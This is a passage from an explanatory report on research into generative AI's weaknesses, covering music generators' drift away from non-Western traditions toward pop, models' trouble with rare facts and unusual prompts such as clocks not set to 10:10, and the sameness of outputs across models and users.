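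Some of the regional gap may come from the prompts. A short Wikipedia article gives Gemini little information about an artist, and even a perfect generator would produce a generic song from a vague description. Small samples also tend to inflate the Fréchet distance, and some countries have only 75 generated songs. But the kernel distance, which is less sensitive to sample size, shows a similar pattern. The researchers tested Suno v4, and Suno has since released v5 and v6.

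### Ghazals that sound like pop

A ghazal is a poem in rhyming couplets, and in South Asia singers often set it to a raga. Solak and colleagues found that Suno's ghazals were closer to real pop songs than to real recordings by the ghazal artists. The same was true of its opera. Mureka's songs were closer to pop and rock in five of the six regional genres with the worst scores.

Geography does not fully explain which genres score badly. K-pop and southern hip hop, which have large audiences and plenty of recordings online, scored nearly as well as mainstream styles. Soukous, a dance music from Central Africa, scored badly, but so did Australian pub rock.

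Solak and colleagues also published examples in which human listeners agreed that a song sounded closer to the mainstream than to the artist it was based on. Because the researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, the examples show that listeners can notice the drift, but not how often it happens.

### What makes a raga or makam

A 2019 study of Indian and Turkish music, *Understanding and Classifying Cultural Music Using Melodic Features*, defines a raga or makam as a scale with a particular arrangement of notes and characteristic melodic movements. A generator can therefore use the right scale and still produce the wrong raga, or a pop melody that isn't a raga at all. For example, the Hindustani ragas Bhupali and Deshkar use the same five notes, but Bhupali dwells on the third note of the major scale and Deshkar on the sixth.

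The notes may also fall between the keys of a piano. Musicians measure small intervals in cents, with 100 cents between neighboring keys and 1,200 in an octave. Turkish theory divides the octave into 53 commas of about 23 cents each. An interval of seven commas is 158 cents, so rounding it to the nearest piano interval, 200 cents, makes the upper note 42 cents too high, which is easy to hear.

Much of the expression in Hindustani music comes from how a singer moves between notes. A *meend* is a long glide from one note to another, and a *murki* is a quick turn around a note. If a generator replaces a glide with two separate notes, a transcription might look correct, but the melody would lose much of its character.

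Rhythm in Hindustani music follows cycles. The most common, teental, has 16 beats in four groups of four. The drummer marks one part of the cycle by leaving out the deep, resonant strokes, and improvised phrases often aim for the first beat of the next cycle. A pop drum loop can have 16 beats but lack these features. Turkish music has similar cycles, called *usul*, many with groups of unequal length.

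Some models cannot produce these features. The *Anticipatory Music Transformer* (2023) writes notes rather than sound, using the 12 pitches of the piano, so it cannot express a comma or a continuous glide. Models that generate audio don't have this limit, since a recording can contain any pitch, but they still have to learn when to use each one.

### Asking for a quarter-tone

In *MazzikaAI*, Du, Abdeljaouad and colleagues (2026) tested whether detailed prompts could make an audio model play a pitch that falls between two piano keys. Their program accompanies a person at a keyboard by continually rewriting the prompt for Lyria RealTime, a Google model that generates music as a continuous stream. They tested it on bayati, an Arabic *maqam*, or mode. The second note of bayati lies about 150 cents above the first, halfway between two keys.

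The researchers replayed the same keyboard performance six times. Three runs used prompts that described bayati in detail, including its quarter-tones and ornaments, and three used prompts that described a generic Western scale. Software estimated the melody's pitch in short slices of time. When the melody was near the second note, it was within 25 cents of the right pitch in 59.4% of slices with the bayati prompts and 24.1% with the Western ones.

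The improvement is smaller than it looks from these percentages. From similar amounts of audio, the model produced the right pitch in about 386 of 650 slices with the bayati prompts and 369 of 1,530 with the Western-scale prompts. The bayati prompts mainly made the wrong versions of the note rarer. When Du and colleagues measured the full sound instead of the melody, they found the energy split almost evenly between the quarter-tone and the piano notes on either side, whichever prompt they used. The model often passed through the quarter-tone but did not use it as a fixed note of the scale.

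Poor results could also come from how a model links words to music. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) argues this about a model that generated music from descriptions of tastes. It attributes the problem to the part that interprets text, which is skewed toward English, and finds no comparable gap in the range of sounds the model can produce, even though the training music was mostly Western. If this is right, a model might already be able to play bayati, and users would only need a better way to request it. The Lyria experiment gives this idea limited support, because detailed wording changed the melody but did not produce a stable quarter-tone.

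### Adding small modules

Retraining a large music model for every tradition would take a lot of computation, and some traditions have few recordings to train on. It takes less computation to add an adapter to the model and train only the adapter. An adapter is a small network that compresses the output of one of the model's layers, transforms it, expands it again and usually adds the result to the original output.

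In *Music for All*, researchers tried to adapt MusicGen, which predicts tokens, and Mustango, a diffusion model, to Hindustani and makam music. *Identifying bias in generative music models*, an article from the researchers' own university, MBZUAI, reports moderate improvements in some cases. In the article, Mehta, one of the researchers, also says that the models began to forget what they had learned before.

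In a larger experiment in October 2025, Mehta, Chauhan and Choudhury (*Exploring Adapter Design Tradeoffs for Low Resource Music Generation*) trained adapters on 209 hours of Hindustani music and 157 hours of makam, cut into clips of up to 30 seconds. The prompts named the mode, rhythmic cycle and instruments, for example a performance in raga Bhairavi and teental with voice, tabla and harmonium.

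Adapters in the middle layers of MusicGen often reduced the output to beeps or static, while adapters in the last layers could add ornaments and microtonal phrasing without destroying the music. The researchers think the middle layers hold basic knowledge of timbre, harmony and rhythm that the small datasets could not replace. They tried adapters with 2 million to 70 million parameters, and about 40 million worked best overall. Smaller adapters could not capture enough of the music, and the largest sometimes made the output worse. Training the best MusicGen adapters took only 20 to 22 hours on a graphics processor.

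Automatic scores and listeners disagreed about which model was better.

| Tradition | Best Fréchet distance, MusicGen | Best Fréchet distance, Mustango | Listeners' choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindustani | 10.0 | 6.4 | MusicGen |
| Turkish makam | 13.0 | 8.4 | MusicGen |

Mustango used a wider range of instruments and melodies, so its output as a whole was closer to the real recordings. But its notes were often misaligned or out of tune, and listeners preferred MusicGen's clearer, more repetitive pieces.

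The listening test had only two judges, one of them a music expert, and ten prompts for each tradition. The judges rated clarity, pleasantness and freedom from defects, but did not separately assess whether the melody followed the requested raga. All five models in the test had adapters, so the results show which adapter the judges preferred but not how much any adapter improved on the original model. The 30-second clips were also too short to show how a raga unfolds, since a performance may introduce its notes gradually over many minutes.

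Training a model on one musical tradition might help it with others. *CultureMERT* (2025) describes a network that analyzes music instead of generating it. Further training on Turkish makam improved its results on Carnatic music, from southern India, and vice versa. Both traditions use microtones and improvisation within modes. If generators behave the same way, developers could train on related traditions together and need fewer recordings of each.

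### Who sings, and in which language?

There is much less evidence about the voices in generated songs than about the faces in generated pictures. *SongEval* (2025), which introduces the dataset used to train the SongEval judge model, compares how long male and female voices sing. In 103 Chinese-language songs labeled "world music", men sang 59% of the time and women 41%. This covers only one genre in one language. A proper audit would use prompts that don't specify the singer's sex, as audits of image generators do.

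Languages are also unevenly represented. *Data-Driven Analysis of Text-Conditioned AI-Generated Music* (2025) covers 101,953 songs from Suno and Udio, more than 90% of which are in just 15 languages. This may reflect who uses the services more than which languages they can generate singing in. In GlobalDISCO, the services accepted lyrics in many other languages, but Solak and colleagues did not check whether the singing matched the lyrics.

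Embedding networks can also link a singer's gender to genre. *Beyond Genre* (2025) tested four of them. It found the direction in each network's internal activity that corresponds to female vocals, then checked whether moving in that direction made a genre label more likely. Female vocals were associated with R&B and soul, but the association with classical music was negative in one network and positive in the other three. MuQ-MuLan, one of the networks used for GlobalDISCO, was trained on text as well as audio and showed stronger links between gender and genre. If such a network is used to filter training songs, a generator could pick up these links, just as it could pick up SongEval's bias toward pop.

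### Can Western-trained embeddings judge other music?

The same networks are used to measure how well generators imitate other traditions, so a network trained on little music from a tradition may give inaccurate measurements for it. According to the survey of more than a million hours, 44% of the training clips for PANNs, another network used for GlobalDISCO, contain a guitar and only 1.35% contain a sitar.

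How software represents sound before a network processes it can add to the problem. Many systems divide sound into mel bands, which follow a scale of perceived pitch from Western listening experiments around 1940. *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (Chauhan and Pundhir, 2026) uses a common version with 40 bands. Around 300 hertz, these bands are about 66 hertz apart, while a quarter-tone is only 9 hertz. The network can detect a quarter-tone somewhat more easily in the higher overtones, where the interval covers more hertz.

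They trained networks that were identical except that some used mel bands and others used a constant-Q transform, whose bands are spaced at equal musical intervals. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Task | Mel bands | Constant-Q |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying Western music | 72.4 | 72.9 |
| Classifying non-Western music | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| Recognizing semitones | 91.3 | 92.1 |
| Recognizing quarter-tones | 67.4 | 84.2 |

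The gap between Western and non-Western music in the first column is not a fair measure of bias, because sorting the Turkish collection into 155 makams is harder than sorting the Western ones into 8 or 10 genres. The improvement with constant-Q is better evidence of bias, since only the representation changed. Mel bands discard information that matters more for distinguishing quarter-tones than semitones.

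Insensitivity to tuning could make the generators in GlobalDISCO look better than they are. If Suno sang a ghazal in piano tuning and the network did not detect the difference, the measured distance would be too small. This insensitivity is therefore unlikely to explain the regional gaps by itself. The size of the gaps is still uncertain, because other errors could increase the distance. For example, a network might react to the noise in an old recording and rate a clean generated song as a poor match, even if the melody was right.

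Large music models can be useful outside Western music. *Universal Music Representations?* (2025) reports that approaches based on these models achieved the best results to date on five of six datasets, although results were worse for traditions further from Western music. Larger models usually did better on non-Western music.

Listening tests can reveal faults that no one thought to measure. Du and colleagues had two expert musicians play with their system, and the musicians' most consistent complaint was that the accompaniment kept a constant tempo instead of following the player. The study's pitch measurements could not have shown this. Experts could also try to name the raga or makam in generated clips without seeing the prompt. Mixing in real recordings would show how often they succeed on human performances. None of these studies included such a test.

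## Why do models do worse on rare and unfamiliar inputs?

An input can be unfamiliar to a model in three ways. It can concern something rare in the training data, such as a minor painter or a Turkish makam. It can combine familiar things in a new way, as in a prompt for a cow playing the harp. Or it can concern something the training data lack altogether, such as a board game invented last week. More recordings would help a music generator with makam, but nobody can collect examples of every possible combination.

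Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether a test input is rare or entirely new to a model. A riddle that looks new may have circulated on a forum for years, and a painter who seems obscure may have a chapter in a book licensed for training. Even with open data, the answer depends on what one counts. Photographs of a clock at 2:35 may be rare, but clocks and the time 2:35 are both familiar, so a prompt for such a photograph can count as both a rare input and a new combination of familiar things.

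### How accuracy rises with frequency

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used their access to the training data to count, for each factual question, the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer. For a question about where Dante was born, these are the documents that name both Dante and Florence. The count is approximate, since a document can mention both without stating the fact. Models were better at answering questions with many such documents. Larger models learned more of the rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

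*CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a set of commonsense questions about obscure subjects, notes that Kandpal and colleagues found a causal relationship as well as a correlation. This counts against the possibility that the pattern arises only because questions about well-known subjects are easier.

Udandarao and colleagues' *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) found a similar relationship for pictures. It covers models that match pictures with text, trained on open collections of 3 million to 400 million captioned images, as well as image generators such as Stable Diffusion. Performance on a concept followed a log-linear trend, which for accuracy means

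accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of training examples)

Suppose *a* is 0 and *b* is 10 percentage points (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Training pictures of the concept | Accuracy | Extra pictures for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% | |
| 1,000 | 30% | 900 |
| 10,000 | 40% | 9,000 |
| 100,000 | 50% | 90,000 |

Each gain of 10 points takes ten times as many extra pictures as the one before. If the web has only 100 photographs of a species of beetle, collecting more data from the web cannot get a model past 20%. The singleton theorem concerns facts that a model has never seen, but these results suggest that seeing a fact a few times is often not enough to learn it. A network changes only slightly with each example, and a fact that appears twice in trillions of tokens adds almost nothing to the penalty that training minimizes.

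The models in both studies are old, and newer ones know far more. But *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey by researchers at Google, concludes that although scale has improved average performance, failures persist on knowledge that is rare, specialized, cultural or tied to a particular time.

### Likely and unlikely answers

Frequency can affect performance even on tasks that require no factual knowledge. McCoy and colleagues' *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) tested GPT-4 on simple procedures, such as counting letters and decoding a cipher. The table shows one result from that paper, on swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with a neighboring word, and two that *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) summarizes.

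| Task | Accuracy, likely answer | Accuracy, unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the letters in a list | 97% (answer: 30) | 17% (answer: 29) |
| Decoding a simple cipher | 51% | 13% |
| Swapping articles with neighboring words | 83% | 2% |

The same procedure works in both columns, so how common the answer is should not matter, but a model that predicts text in effect multiplies how well an answer fits the prompt by how common the answer is. Suppose the list makes 29 twice as plausible as 30, but 30 is five times as common in text. The products are 2 for 29 and 5 for 30, so the model answers 30. If it first wrote out the letters and numbered them, the evidence for 29 would be so strong that how common 30 is would hardly matter.

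Unlikely inputs may also explain the swapping result. When the correct output was an unlikely string of words, the input usually was too, and McCoy and colleagues could not separate the two effects. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and the reasoning that later models do before answering should help most with tasks like these.

### Clocks at ten past ten

Image generators often produce a common picture when the prompt asks for an uncommon one. OpenRouter's *Full wine glass* tests them with a prompt for white wine level with the rim, because almost every photograph of wine shows a glass about a third full. *Improving Physical Object State Representation in Text-to-Image Generative Systems* (2025) shows similar failures by commercial models on prompts such as a cup filled to the brim with hot coffee. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often current models fail.

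Clocks make a good test of image models, because the angles of the two hands show whether the time is right. Watch advertisements usually show 10:10. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) reports that Flux.2 drew that time in 48% of its pictures and Google's Nano Banana in 47%, although the prompts asked for various times. If the models had picked at random from the 720 possible times, about 0.1% of the pictures would show 10:10.

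In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) tested 20 current models in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three clocks set to 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20.

| Request | All three correct | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time given | – | 69% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| Position of each hand described in words | 30% | 18% |
| Same description plus a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

Models differed widely. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 drew every requested time correctly from digits alone, so image generators can overcome the 10:10 default. Flux.2 Max and Microsoft's MAI Image 2.5 drew 10:10 on every clock, whatever time the prompt gave in words or digits. In some pictures from a pilot test, the models printed the requested time on the dial or in a date window but left the hands at 10:10, copying the digits without converting them into angles.

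A clock counted as correct if the minute hand was within five minutes of the right place and the hour hand was close enough. Halving these limits lowered the success rate for digits from 34% to 19%. Language models read the clocks, and the two main readers agreed on 96% of them, but nobody has yet checked by eye a sample of the readings they agreed on.

Training photographs seem likely to cause the 10:10 default, though Cazzaniga did not test this. If most pictures of clocks show 10:10 and their captions don't mention the time, a network can learn to draw clocks well without learning what "2:35" should look like.

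Good results on clocks do not guarantee good results on other unusual prompts. When the times were given in digits, Nano Banana Pro drew all three clocks correctly in none of 9 pictures on one platform and 3 of 18 on another. Yet Hu and colleagues found that it beat GPT-Image-2.5 by about 5 percentage points on GenOlympiad's prompts that contradict common sense. The clock problem is well known, so some developers may have fixed it specifically.

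### Unusual combinations and altered laws

*Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance* (2023) compared how often a relation between two things appeared in the training data with how well an image generator drew it. The generator drew some relations correctly even though they had appeared at most ten times. When it failed on a very rare relation, it tended to leave out one of the two things, whereas when it failed on a common one, it drew both but showed the wrong relation, often a more common one.

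Lei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Text-to-Image Models Inductivist Turkeys?*, tested 14 models on scenes that break the laws of the real world. Each of their 1,092 scenarios has three prompts. The first might show an apple falling from a tree. The second would describe a world where gravity pulls upward and the apple rises, and the third would describe the same world without mentioning what the apple does. A vision-language model scored the pictures from 0 to 1:

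| Model | Real world | Altered law, outcome stated | Altered law, outcome not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Seedream 5.0 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.23 |

All 14 models scored lower on the altered worlds. The scoring exaggerates the drop somewhat, particularly for weaker models, because a picture of an altered world got zero if the same model's real-world picture scored below 0.5. The size of the drop also depends on the judge. A second judge gave Nano Banana Pro 0.67 instead of 0.76 when the prompt stated the outcome.

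To find the cause, Lei and colleagues ran two simpler tests on ten open models. In the first, the models drew pairs of things, some that often appear together and some that seldom do. They averaged about 0.97 on the common pairs and 0.85 on the rare ones, so they could usually draw an unfamiliar combination. In the second, the models had to apply explicit rules to plain symbols, and they averaged 0.38 with ordinary rules and 0.33 with altered ones.

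Lei and colleagues conclude that models have more trouble with altered rules than with unusual combinations. But the models were nearly as bad at applying ordinary rules, which suggests that they struggle with rules in general. Replacing an object's name with a description improved scores on the altered worlds by 0.01 to 0.09, so the name seems to make models slightly more likely to draw the object in its usual form.

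### Right once or right every time

A small change to a familiar question can also produce an error. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture or naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The tasks form 136 families, and according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, each has one original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout.

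The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all versions of a question in a family, they averaged 85.8%, with GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest at 92.4%. Given several chances, these five models could solve every family, so they were able to answer the questions but did not do so reliably.

Part of the drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. So the drop doesn't show that the models found the variations harder than the originals. The questions are also harder for models than typical easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once in four tries. The lower figure still matters more to a user who needs the same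 simple task done correctly hundreds of times.

Repeated tests can also distinguish occasional mistakes from tasks a model cannot do. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested each model three times on 226 questions about changes in land, based on satellite pictures.

| Model | Right every time | Right once or twice | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 193 | 13 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 190 | 20 | 16 |
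| GPT-6 Astra | 174 | 18 | 34 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 42 | 100 | 84 |

Comparing repeated answers could reveal many of Luna's mistakes. It would help less with Opus, which failed all three times on most of the questions it got wrong. The six leading models had mixed results about three times as often on questions that involved mapping as on those that involved calculating from recorded data.

### Do models only recombine their training data?

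Lei and colleagues ask whether image generators understand causes or only match patterns. Their paper's title refers to Bertrand Russell's story of a turkey that expects food from the farmer every day, until he kills it for Thanksgiving. Skeptics similarly argue that language models can only recombine what was in their training data. GPT-4's trouble with the number 29 fits that view, as does image generators' tendency to draw clocks showing 10:10.

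Recent mathematics is strong evidence that models can do more than repeat or imitate their training data. Kelly and colleagues mention AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and a reported formalization of the generalized Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Mathematicians had tried for more than a century to prove the original Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, before AI helped to prove it in November 2026. The training data could not have contained a proof that nobody had found, and text that only resembled a proof would have failed the check.

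The proofs refute the claim that models can only recombine what they have seen, if "recombine" means repeating or blending passages. The chemistry models mentioned earlier also went beyond copying when they proposed correct formulas that were not in their training data. If "recombine" includes any new arrangement of known definitions and methods, the claim is probably true, but it also describes most proofs by people and sets no clear limit on what a model can discover.

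A model can help prove a famous conjecture and still draw a clock wrong. In mathematics, it can make many attempts while a checker rejects the failures, so it needs only one success, whereas an ordinary request for a picture gets one attempt and no check. The proofs are also weak evidence of how models handle wholly new kinds of input, because a famous conjecture comes with a large literature and familiar notation.

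### More data, examples and reasoning

Adding training data is most efficient when a subject is very rare, because the early gains on the log-linear curve take few added examples. It may have side effects, though. The music models that researchers adapted to raga and makam began to lose what they had learned before. Some facts are rare because they are private, like a schoolteacher's birthday, and Badhe and colleagues list privacy among the open problems in this area. Data alone also can't cover every combination. 1,000 objects with 100 possible states each make 100,000 object-state pairs, and a scene with two such objects can take about 5 billion forms.

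Supplying material with the prompt avoids retraining the model. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval made accuracy depend less on how often a fact appeared in training, but retrieval works only if some document contains the fact and the search finds it. On the 18 image models that accepted a drawing, Cazzaniga's drawing of the dials raised the success rate from 38% with digits to 75%. However, the user must already have a correct drawing, and some models copied its flat style.

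*In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that examples can help models interpret unusual pictures as well as draw them. The examples were hard to make. The researchers used Gemini to edit pictures, for instance by changing an animal's number of legs, and had to reject some of the results. Some of the rejected pictures may have reverted to the familiar form, while others were ambiguous or poorly drawn.

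Reasoning helps when the hard part is working out the answer. A version of the open model BAGEL that reasons before drawing scored 0.26 instead of 0.15 on prompts that described an altered world without stating the outcome. Its real-world score also rose, from 0.73 to 0.82, so part of the gain was not specific to altered worlds. On GenOlympiad's prompts that contradict common sense, having GPT-5.6 Sol rewrite the prompt raised GPT-Image-2.5's success rate from 23.0% to 33.0%.

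Reasoning helps less when the model cannot see or draw what it needs to. On Humanity's First Exam, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved perception far less than it improved text and symbolic tasks. Cazzaniga's descriptions of the clock hands already included the geometry the image generators needed, but worked no better than giving the time in digits. *Continuous Angular Control* gives the generator the angles directly instead of describing them in words. That suits clocks, but controlling how full a glass is would need a separate encoding.

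## Why do outputs resemble one another?

Cazzaniga found that image generators usually draw clocks at 10:10 when the prompt gives no time. None of those pictures is wrong, because any time would be acceptable. Similarly, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Verbalized Sampling* that language models asked repeatedly to name a US state kept answering with a few, such as California and Texas. Every answer is correct, but together they leave out most states. A test that grades one answer at a time cannot detect this repetition, which matters when one person wants many ideas or when many people ask for the same thing.

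### Measuring variety

To measure how varied a model's answers are, researchers ask it the same question many times, turn the answers into embeddings and average the cosine similarity of all pairs. To compare two models, they pair each answer from one with each answer from the other. A similarity of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction, and unrelated texts score close to 0. Researchers often report diversity as 1 minus the average similarity.

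*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three product ideas for students: an adjustable book holder, a laptop riser, and a strap that attaches a water bottle to a backpack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two, which are both stands, have a similarity of 0.6, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to the strap. The average similarity is about 0.27, and diversity is one minus that average, or 0.73. Replacing the strap with a third stand would lower the diversity, however good the stand was.

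### Twenty-five models and a river

For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to a request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as close, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in descriptions of phone cases, and two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word.

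Answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that this comparison is too easy, since two answers to the same request share a topic and a format. They looked instead at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same question.

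Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models for metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers included a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People also often compare time to a river, and have done so since Heraclitus. Neither study has human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some online, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

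### Students against chatbots

Terwiesch and colleagues compared 200 ideas from students with 200 from GPT-4 for products that would sell to college students for less than $50. Potential customers were more willing to buy GPT-4's products on average, and its ideas were seven times as likely to rank in the top 10%. But GPT-4's ideas were also more alike, with an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.22 for the students' ideas. At least 80% of this gap remained after a language model rewrote all the ideas, so the difference was mostly in content, not style. Data from three other studies showed the same pattern.

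Newer models came closer to the students:

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four companies' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | 0.756 |
| GPT-4o, in lists of 100 | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organizers | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

The pool's diversity did not differ significantly from the students'. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who warn that combining models may add little variety. The last row suggests that the studies may disagree because they collected answers differently. A model writing a list of 100 ideas has access to its earlier ones and can avoid repeating them, whereas Jiang and colleagues collected each answer separately. Separate sessions are closer to a thousand strangers asking a chatbot for the same thing, so the pooled result probably overstates how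 varied the answers they get would be.

### Writers with an AI assistant

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested whether stories stay varied when people get ideas from a chatbot but write the text themselves. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story each. One group worked alone, another could request one story idea from GPT-4, and a third could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories. Those from the third group scored 8.1% higher for novelty and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which covered suitability for the audience and the chance of publication.

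The stories written with AI help were also more alike. On a scale of 0 to 100, the average similarity between a story and the rest of its group was 90.0 for people working alone. It was 0.9 points higher with one AI idea and 0.7 points higher with up to five. These increases are small, but scores among the unaided writers spanned only 8.1 points. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains from using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

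Later studies mostly agree. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) reviewed 28 studies and found that AI help lowered the diversity of people's ideas by 0.86 standard deviations, a large effect. In an extreme case cited in *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), only 6% of the toy ideas people produced with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% without it.

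The effect may depend on everyone using the same assistant. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story experiment with ideas from varied AI personas and found no significant increase in similarity. The repeat had only 97 stories, but its margin of error excludes a rise as large as the original one. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that variety falls as more people adopt the same AI agent, and that more varied agents help preserve it.

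### Lighthouses, palaces and pop songs

Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected two models in a loop. Stable Diffusion XL drew a picture from a prompt, a second model described the picture, and the description became the next prompt. After 100 rounds, 700 runs from diverse starting prompts had converged on 12 dominant motifs, including stormy lighthouses and palatial interiors.

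According to Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, the pictures also settled on generic motifs with other models, longer prompts and more randomness. In runs of up to 1,000 rounds, this happened after about 100 rounds, but the pictures sometimes switched to a different generic motif several hundred rounds later. Hintze attributes this to the training pictures, which show what people like to photograph.

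Repeatedly describing an image and generating a new one from the description shows which images the models default to, but it exaggerates how similar outputs are in ordinary use. Each description leaves out details, and the image generator fills the gaps with something common. After 100 rounds, almost nothing of the original prompt remains, whereas a user normally asks for a picture once.

For music, the closest evidence is that generated regional songs drift toward pop. The distance measures in that research combine how much the generated songs vary with how far they are from real ones, so they do not show how alike the generated songs are. A direct test would be to generate many songs from one prompt and compare them with songs that different composers wrote from the same brief.

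### Why the common answer wins

One cause is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Before picking a token, the software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 0.6, "thief" 0.3 and "weaver" 0.1. A temperature of 1 leaves these unchanged. A temperature of 0.5 squares them, which gives 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 after rescaling. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, but the text often stops making sense. The setting made only a modest difference in Terwiesch and colleagues' tests, where GPT-4o's diversity was 0.618 at a temperature of 0 and 0.679 at 1.

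Strong guidance also makes generated images more alike. Suppose an image generator can draw two kinds of lighthouse scene that are equally common overall, but the caption "a lighthouse" has a probability of 0.9 for the first kind and 0.6 for the second. At a guidance weight of 1, the first kind appears 1.5 times as often as the second. At a weight of 4, it appears roughly 1.5⁴, or about 5, times as often.

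Post-training also narrows the range, partly because people like what is familiar. Zhang and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of responses that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters tended to find a response more helpful if a pretrained model considered it more probable. For answers that are otherwise equally good, preference training should then produce

new probability ∝ (pretrained probability)^(1 + *α*/*β*)

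Here *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for familiar text, which Zhang and colleagues estimated at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the pretrained model. *β* controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its pretrained version. If *α* and *β* are equal, the exponent is 2, and the probability of "river" again rises from 0.6 to 0.78. A smaller *β* would raise it further.

But the raters cannot be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems by one model, Tulu 3, at different stages of its training. Diversity was 45.4% after pretraining, 20.8% after fine-tuning on example responses and 10.8% after preference training, so about 70% of the loss came before preference training. *Strategically Diverse Sampling for Self-Training* (2026) cites research which found that the stage responsible for the loss varied with the training procedure, and that changes to sampling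 alone could not restore the lost variety.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Post-trained models may retain information about answers they seldom give. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that one model produced the digit 3 in 94.5% of 200 runs. Verbalized sampling, a remedy proposed by Zhang and colleagues, asks the model to describe the distribution of possible answers. For example, a prompt might request five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. Although the most likely single joke is a stereotyped one, the most likely list should reflect the range of jokes in the training data.

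On poems, stories and jokes, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one item at a time. People also noticed a difference when they rated pairs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One at a time | Several at once | Several with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

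For jokes, nearly all the gain came from asking for several at once. The probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

Later tests found less benefit. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the valid answers to simple questions when the prompt asked for all of them and allowed up to 100. Asking for probabilities as well lowered this to 87.2%. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tested a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Verbalized sampling closed 12% of the gap between the model's output and the intended distribution, while extra training closed 36%. Zhang and colleagues found larger gains in larger models, so the result from this small model is weak evidence about leading chatbots.

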